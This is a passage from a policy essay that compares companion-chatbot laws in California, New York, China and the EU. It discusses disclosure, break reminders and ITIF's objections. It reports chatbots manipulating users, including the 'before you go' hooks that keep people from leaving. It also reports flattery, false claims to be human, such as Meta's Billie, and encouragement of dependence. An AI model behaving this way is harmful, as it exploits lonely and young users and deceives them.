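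Most participants knew that the chatbot was a machine and that it tended to agree with them. They kept using it because they had nothing better at that hour or price. The researchers conclude that such users lack options rather than information, so disclosure will not help them much. This is a serious objection to treating informed consent as sufficient.

The researchers have weaker evidence for their claim that companies have optimized these assistants for engagement. Participants noticed that replies kept ending in questions, and one who told the chatbot to stop got another reply promising not to bother them. But the chatbot may have learned to end with questions because raters liked offers of help, just as a chatbot can learn to flatter because users like praise. OpenAI's attention to return visits partly supports the researchers' claim, but it does not show that anyone trained the chatbot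 to keep talking when a user tries to leave. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample was small and self-selected.

One proposal is for operators to build in friction, such as stopping points that users set for themselves, changes in the chatbot's behavior when a conversation becomes long or repetitive, and referrals to human help. Compulsory limits would be hardest on people with nowhere else to go, and a referral is of little use to someone who can't afford a therapist. Stopping points that users choose avoid these problems. If a user tells ChatGPT at the start of the evening that she wants to be in bed by eleven, it can remind her at eleven and stop asking questions.

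The researchers also want companies to get separate consent, which users could withdraw, before using emotional disclosures for advertising or training. This consent would not stop courts from demanding chatbot conversations, which lack the legal protection that covers what patients tell a therapist.

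## Laws on companion chatbots in the United States, China and Europe

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, and China's national rules took effect in July 2026. The European Union has no law specifically on companion chatbots, but its AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. The American laws generally require operators to respond to suicidal messages and to tell users that they are talking to AI. Most of the stricter rules, such as those on flattery, romance and time limits, protect only minors.

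### What California's SB 243 requires

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Unlike Shevlin's definition, which depends on what a system's maker intended, the act's definition depends on what the system can do, so it probably includes ChatGPT. The act exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, most video game characters, and simple voice assistants.

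Suppose Mara and two 15-year-olds, Lena and Theo, use the same app in California. Lena gave her real age when she signed up, but Theo claimed to be 19 and the operator has not found out.

| | Mara | Lena | Theo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always | Same as Mara |
| Reminder to take a break | No | At least every three hours | No |
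| Referral to a crisis service after suicidal messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against sexual images and urging sexual conduct | No | Yes | No |

Even Lena may never see a break reminder, because it appears only after three hours, and Chai's founder said a typical session on that app lasts 90 minutes.

Anyone who suffers an actual injury because an operator violated the act can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The act does not specify how to count violations. If an operator failed to send a user 40 required reminders and the user was harmed as a result, the operator might owe $40,000 or only $1,000.

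California legislators had considered stronger protections for adults. An analysis by the California Legislature describes a version that required notices at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterward for users of any age who might otherwise be misled. Another analysis describes a version that required a notice only at the start and had operators report on themselves instead of undergoing outside audits. Some supporters had withdrawn by then. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the final law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

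### How the twelve state laws differ

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that most of the laws cover only humanlike chatbots that can sustain a relationship, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Every law except Hawaii's exempts business tools and other narrow uses. Only the laws in California, Hawaii and New York were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

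All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI, but they differ on when and how often. New York's first companion law, from 2025, requires a reminder every three hours, for adults as well as minors. Washington's will require operators to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Several other states forbid such claims only to minors. Washington's rule would have applied directly to Meta's Billie, which told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real. SB 243 would have required a clear notice, and Meta could have argued that the text at the top of the chat was enough.

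All twelve also require a procedure for detecting suicidal messages and referring the user to help, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot. Chai did not make such referrals in Australia in 2025, so the requirement is worth having. Oregon also requires operators to use clinical expertise to decide what happens when a user remains suicidal after a referral. From July 2027, California will require operators to report their number of referrals each year. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if users are in more distress or if operators get better at detecting it.

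Ten of the twelve laws add protections for minors. These typically include reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that prolong use, such as points for coming back. Colorado and Georgia require operators to make some effort to estimate users' ages, though Georgia limits this according to the risk of sexual content. Connecticut forbids offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, so an operator there may have to withhold the product, whereas elsewhere it can usually defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions.

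### China's rules on dependence, breaks and emergencies

China regulates dependence directly, for adults as well as children. Its earlier regulation focused on content controls, but the December 2025 draft also addressed addiction and other psychological harm (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), took effect on 15 July. It applies to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and services that answer factual questions are exempt unless they offer such interaction.

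Operators may not pander to users in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. They also may not make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. The rule on goals is unusual because it concerns a company's intent, and a company could pursue long conversations while denying that it wanted dependence. But services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must give regulators a safety assessment that covers how long people use them, so officials will have some evidence for checking such a denial.

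The rules do not define dependence, and researchers disagree about what counts. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no proof of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. It is therefore hard for operators to tell when a user has become dependent, though they can still avoid obvious ways of encouraging dependence.

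China's rules require operators to remind every user about the time after more than two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this as a rule only for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules has no such limit. Operators must also give users who show signs of dependence a prominent notice that AI generated the conversation.

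Operators must collect the details of an emergency contact or guardian at registration. If a user is in extreme distress, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or is suffering a major financial loss, the operator must intervene and inform the contact or guardian. The draft would have required a human to take over conversations with suicidal users, but the final text does not specify the form of help.

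Notifying a user's emergency contact could save a life, but it could also endanger a woman if that contact is a husband she has described to the chatbot as violent. California lets operators withhold a notice to a parent if it would put the child at risk of serious harm. The Chinese rules require operators to protect privacy but have no such exception.

Several of the Chinese rules deal with problems that Replika's users faced. Operators must let people copy and delete their chat history, give notice before closing a service where possible, and get separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information. When a user asks to leave, the operator must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This rule would forbid most of the manipulative replies to goodbyes in the 2025 audit, including the "before you go" hook.

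The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has been seriously harmed. MiniMax's companion app earned more than that every half day in 2025, including revenue from users abroad. But authorities can also suspend new registrations or shut down a service, which an operator would fear much more.

### California's time limits for minors

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law, although Raine's parents are suing the company over his death.

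From July 2027, the act reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires an operator to limit anyone under 18, by default, to one hour per session and two hours a day across all its companion chatbots. Push notifications and memory of past conversations must also be off by default, though the rule on memory is somewhat flexible for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.

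The two-hour limit would affect many enthusiastic teenagers, since the average reported use of Character.AI is about two hours a day. But the limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who runs out of time with one companion can move to a competitor's, which may have worse safeguards. The limit could also stop a student who is using a general assistant for a long essay, because the law covers any assistant capable of companionship, whatever its use.

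The act also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, encouraging emotional reliance or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the operator must notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents, but in this situation the act allows either response.

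Large operators must undergo independent child safety audits, the first by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Chai's revenue in early 2025 was far below that threshold. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta will therefore be audited years before most companies that specialize in companion chatbots.

SB 1119 could also leave children without the old protections or the new ones for six months, unless legislators or the courts fix the timetable. It repeals SB 243's rules for known minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement rules don't start until July 2027.

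### New York's twelve restricted features

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter law, which restricts twelve chatbot features from 1 January 2027. According to Common Sense Media's fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the bill's sponsors wrote it with the state's attorney general, who will enforce it. The table summarizes the features in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), with invented examples.

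| Restricted feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions | "I cried when you logged off." |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "As your girlfriend, I think you should stay." |
| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | "I need you tonight." |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're the smartest person I talk to." |
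| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's feelings | "Are you still hurt about Sam?" during algebra |
| Using personal or health details from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | "How was the therapist on Monday?" |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | "Nobody can prove I'm not conscious." |
| Other simulated companionship that the attorney general identifies | Depends on future rules |
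| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Tips for hiding skipped meals |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | "Don't tell your mother about us." |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety safeguards | Continuing a story after a suicidal message |
| Sexually explicit material | Sexual role-play |

The law covers any generative system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, except tools confined to tasks such as customer service or research. An operator can offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a known minor. It can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but can't rely on a user's word alone that they are an adult. Until the state issues detailed rules, operators must offer more than one way to check age, including one that avoids government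 identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately unless another law requires them to keep it.

Operators face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order them to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it. Users get no new right to sue. By contrast, California's new law lets a child sue for actual harm, though a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. Public prosecutors in California can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation.

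Many of the restrictions in New York's law target behavior that companies have little reason to defend, but the wording that covers ordinary conversation is very broad. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that an earlier draft restricted flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety. The enacted version has no such qualification, so it is unclear whether "That's a smart question" is legal. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, raised the same problem in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

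It is also unclear whether a single bad reply breaks the law. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to teenagers and flatters them in one of every 10,000. If each of those 100 replies counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is $2.5 million a day. A cautious company might well make the chatbot curt with teenagers or exclude them.

The rule on memory could make a chatbot less safe. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to take the allergy into account. California avoids this problem by allowing a chatbot to remember information needed for a child's safety.

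### Manipulation and vulnerability under the EU AI Act

Two bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator must show that such a technique materially distorted people's behavior, or was meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also show that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, both a decision they would not otherwise have made and significant harm.

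The "before you go" hook might satisfy most of these conditions. It misleads people into staying when they had decided to leave, but staying an extra minute or so is not significant harm. Harm can accumulate under the Act, so a regulator could try to show that the hook, repeated every night, made people lose sleep or isolated them. The regulator would not have to prove that the company intended the harm, but it would need the kind of long-term evidence that the trials have not yet produced.

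The other ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has similar requirements about distorted behavior and significant harm, but the technique need not be manipulative or deceptive. Wongbandue's case would probably have qualified, given his age and impairment and the fact that a chatbot persuaded him to make a trip on which he died. Mara's case might not, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude loneliness from "specific social or economic situation" on the grounds that anyone can experience it. Exploiting her loneliness could still fall under the ban on manipulation, but a regulator would have to prove that the technique was manipulative or deceptive, as well as proving the harm.

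The better reason for the Commission's reading is that a ban covering every lonely person would be hard to limit, since restaurants and dating apps sell to lonely people too. The fact that anyone can be lonely is a weaker reason, because anyone can also become disabled. Companion operators differ from most businesses that sell to lonely people because their users tell them directly how lonely they are. A narrower rule could forbid operators from using what someone has confided about their loneliness to keep them in a chat or sell them something.

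Since August 2026, the Act has also required operators to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This resembles California's rule for adults.

### Does disclosure produce informed consent?

Most companion chatbot users already know that they are talking to an AI, so they learn little from a notice saying so. SB 243 does not require operators to tell adults the other things they need to know to give informed consent, such as how operators choose the chatbot's replies and use what users confide in it.

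An operator could provide much of the missing information in a few sentences. Chai, for example, might have told new users, "We choose replies partly by predicting whether you'll answer them. The longer you chat, the more advertisements we can show you." That would help users interpret the chatbot's next question. It would also be awkward for the company, which might change how it chooses replies to avoid the embarrassment, as sometimes happens when companies have to disclose their practices.

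Putting these facts in the terms of service would achieve little. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018) describes an experiment in which 543 students signed up for an invented social network. Its terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% did not mention noticing this. Even a notice that people read can't help those who have nothing better to turn to, like many of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed.

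Disclosure is still worthwhile because people have a right to know what they are dealing with, even if they then carry on as before. But it doesn't justify everything the operator does afterward. China's requirement of separate consent before training on sensitive information comes closer to the full standard of consent, because users can accept or refuse that particular use.

### Do reminders help lonely users?

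Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (2026) that repeated reminders may fail or even do harm. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and reminding them of this may not weaken their attachment. Isolated users may also find it painful to hear again that the only one who seems to listen is not a person. The researchers worry that this could make some users lonelier, and that a few in crisis might want to leave the human world to join the companion.

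Their article draws on related research, and they did not test the reminders that the new laws require. They call for studies of when reminders help and when to withhold them. Some experiments suggest that people find a message less comforting when they know it came from AI. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones did, but that people felt less heard when told a reply came from AI. The study tested a single exchange, and the label gave people new information. Someone who has used a companion for a year already knows it is AI, so she may react differently to a reminder, perhaps only with irritation.

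A reminder may leave Mara with less comfort but a more accurate view of the chatbot. If it makes her feel worse because she had begun to believe that the chatbot loved her, that false belief was part of the problem. However, an operator that corrects the belief at midnight and then leaves her alone has not done her much good. It would be better to raise the subject early in the relationship, when the truth would hurt her less.

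The objection to reminding users that a companion is an AI applies less to reminders to take a break. A message such as "You have been chatting for two hours" gives people information they may have lost track of, and it does not disparage the companion. SB 243 combines the two reminders for minors. China's rules separate them but reserve the extra notice about AI for people who seem dependent, and it may hurt those people most.

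Research on gambling suggests that break reminders for companion users will have small effects. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths, in *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up in a Real-World Setting* (2015), compared two pop-up messages across 1.6 million online sessions. Of the players who saw a plain message, 0.67% stopped playing, compared with 1.39% of those who saw a message with more information about their play. Companion users may be more likely to stop, because many don't have a gambling habit, or less likely, because leaving a companion can feel rude.

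Because the state laws take effect at different times, researchers could study whether they affect users' sleep and loneliness. They could survey companion chatbot users in several states before and after the new rules begin in 2027, and compare the changes with those in states without such rules. The comparison would be less reliable if operators introduced the same reminders nationwide, but a company could avoid this problem by randomly varying the reminders' timing and wording where the law allows.

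### ITIF's case for leaving more to parents

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) makes the fullest case against many of these laws. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent cases show a need for effective rules, but thinks legislators are repeating policies that failed for social media. Nearly 100 state bills had been introduced by August 2026, and Ambrose also argues that companies could face differing state laws that are expensive to follow and protect children poorly.

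Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, legal time limits, and bans on targeted advertising or on chatbots for minors. Ambrose also advises legislators not to rely on warning labels, scapegoat sycophancy or promote a story about addiction. In Ambrose's view, such measures can cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults without addressing the real risks.

ITIF's main alternative is a "trustworthy child flag". A parent would mark a device as a child's once, and its operating system would signal this to every app, so that services with age-restricted material could block the child. Chatbots would not need to collect identity documents. ITIF also wants parents to have good controls over time, privacy and content, because families want different things. It supports clear definitions, standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, procedures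 for children's suicidal messages, disclosure of paid content, digital literacy, more research and industry standards. It would also discourage the misuse of fictional characters popular with children.

Much of this is sensible. California has already adopted something similar to the flag. Under SB 1119, operators rely first on age information from the device or app store. They can instead avoid the need to know anyone's age by giving every user the child protections.

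ITIF supports letting parents set time limits and California lets parents change its default limit, so they disagree only about what should happen when a parent does nothing. A child whose parents are busy, absent or unaware of the app would have no limit under ITIF's approach, while California's gives that child two hours a day, which the child cannot extend. This child probably needs the protection more than one with attentive parents, which favors California's default, but may also have fewer people to talk to and so lose more from the limit.

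Ambrose is right to be cautious about addiction, given the review that Dolan describes. But legislators don't need to prove that chatbots are addictive before they stop a persona from begging a 12-year-old to stay. The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed than the word "scapegoat" suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a flattering chatbot made people slightly less satisfied with human contact, but they studied adults, and only for three weeks. Their finding supports making chatbots less sycophantic, but it is a weak basis for fining a company over one compliment to a child.

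Differing state laws are a burden, especially for small companies. Congress could remove that burden by passing a national standard. If states waited for it to act, children would have only the protections that operators chose to offer in the meantime.

### Free speech, age checks and lost benefits

Brinsa recounts that Tech:NYC, an industry group that includes Google and Meta, told reporters that New York's law raises free speech concerns and could restrict tutoring and coding tools. The Garcia case did not settle how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, but *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) may help the industry. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state cannot create a new category of forbidden speech just because the audience is young.

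Rules about flattery and opinions are vulnerable to this argument because they depend on what the chatbot says. Disclosure rules are easier to defend, since courts usually allow states to require short factual statements in commerce. Age checks for sexual material are also easier to defend, because in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required them for pornographic websites. That ruling does not clearly extend to making adults prove their age before a chatbot may give them an opinion about a film.

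Supporters can reply that a chatbot's claim to need the user is closer to a sales technique than to a political opinion, and a state can forbid a shop assistant to lie to children about a product. This is a good defense of the rules against chatbots falsely claiming to be human or making users feel guilty for leaving, but it doesn't justify the ban on answering "What do you think?" Legislators could make New York's law easier to defend by limiting it to appeals that deceive children or pressure them to keep using the product.

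Age checks also put adults' privacy at risk. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that hackers who attacked a contractor might have obtained the identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal age decisions. New York's rules on deletion and anonymous methods reduce this risk if operators and their contractors follow them. An adult who still refuses an age check can use the restricted version, which works almost as well for translating a letter but is much worse for companionship.

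The Business Council, a New York employers' group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from using increasingly essential tools. This is an exaggeration if companies can build a plain version for teenagers, but some may find it cheaper to exclude them. Those who lose out would then include teenagers like the one who practiced romantic conversations on Character.AI before talking to a crush. Nobody has measured how many teenagers benefit in this way or how many the law would protect from harm.

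### Why lonely adults get less protection

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) begins its analysis of SB 1119 by connecting companion chatbots to a "societal loneliness epidemic", but the bill protects only children. A 17-year-old Californian could have a two-hour limit and a companion that must not encourage her to rely on it. Once she turns 18, her protection could consist of a crisis procedure and, if she might otherwise be misled, a notice that the companion is AI.

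There are defensible reasons for treating adults differently from children. Adults have the right to make choices that others think unwise, and many would resent the state deciding how long they can talk to a companion. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic argument against paternalism, explicitly excludes children. The average effects in the trials were also very small and don't show enough harm to justify limiting adults' use. A two-hour daily limit could take away the best part of a housebound widow's day.

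A rule that restrains only the operator leaves adults free to do as they like. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) opposes overriding a person's voluntary choice but accepts making sure that the choice is voluntary. By that standard, states could extend several of their rules for minors to adults without treating them like children, such as the rules against chatbots claiming to be human or discouraging users from taking breaks.

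Some adults want flattery and romance, so the law could let operators offer both to adults but require chatbots to wait until the user asks, as Meta's personas should have done. It could also require operators to offer time limits that adults set for themselves.

It is harder to decide whether the law should single out vulnerable adults. China requires operators to give elderly users extra guidance and safety warnings, though many people of 75 need them less than a grieving man of 40. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) criticizes the measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups and proposes adding mental condition as a criterion. That would match the risk better, but operators would have to infer people's mental health from their conversations, which they would not need to do if the rules applied to every user.

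Consumer law already gives adults some protection. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, ABC News reports. But such suits usually come after the harm, and a lonely person who has grown attached to a companion may not complain, because she doesn't know that the operator timed an offer for when she felt worst or because she fears losing the companion.

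Letting adults use companions for as long as they like respects them, but it is neglect to let operators plead with them, make it hard for them to leave or exploit what they confide, because no adult needs those practices to enjoy a companion.
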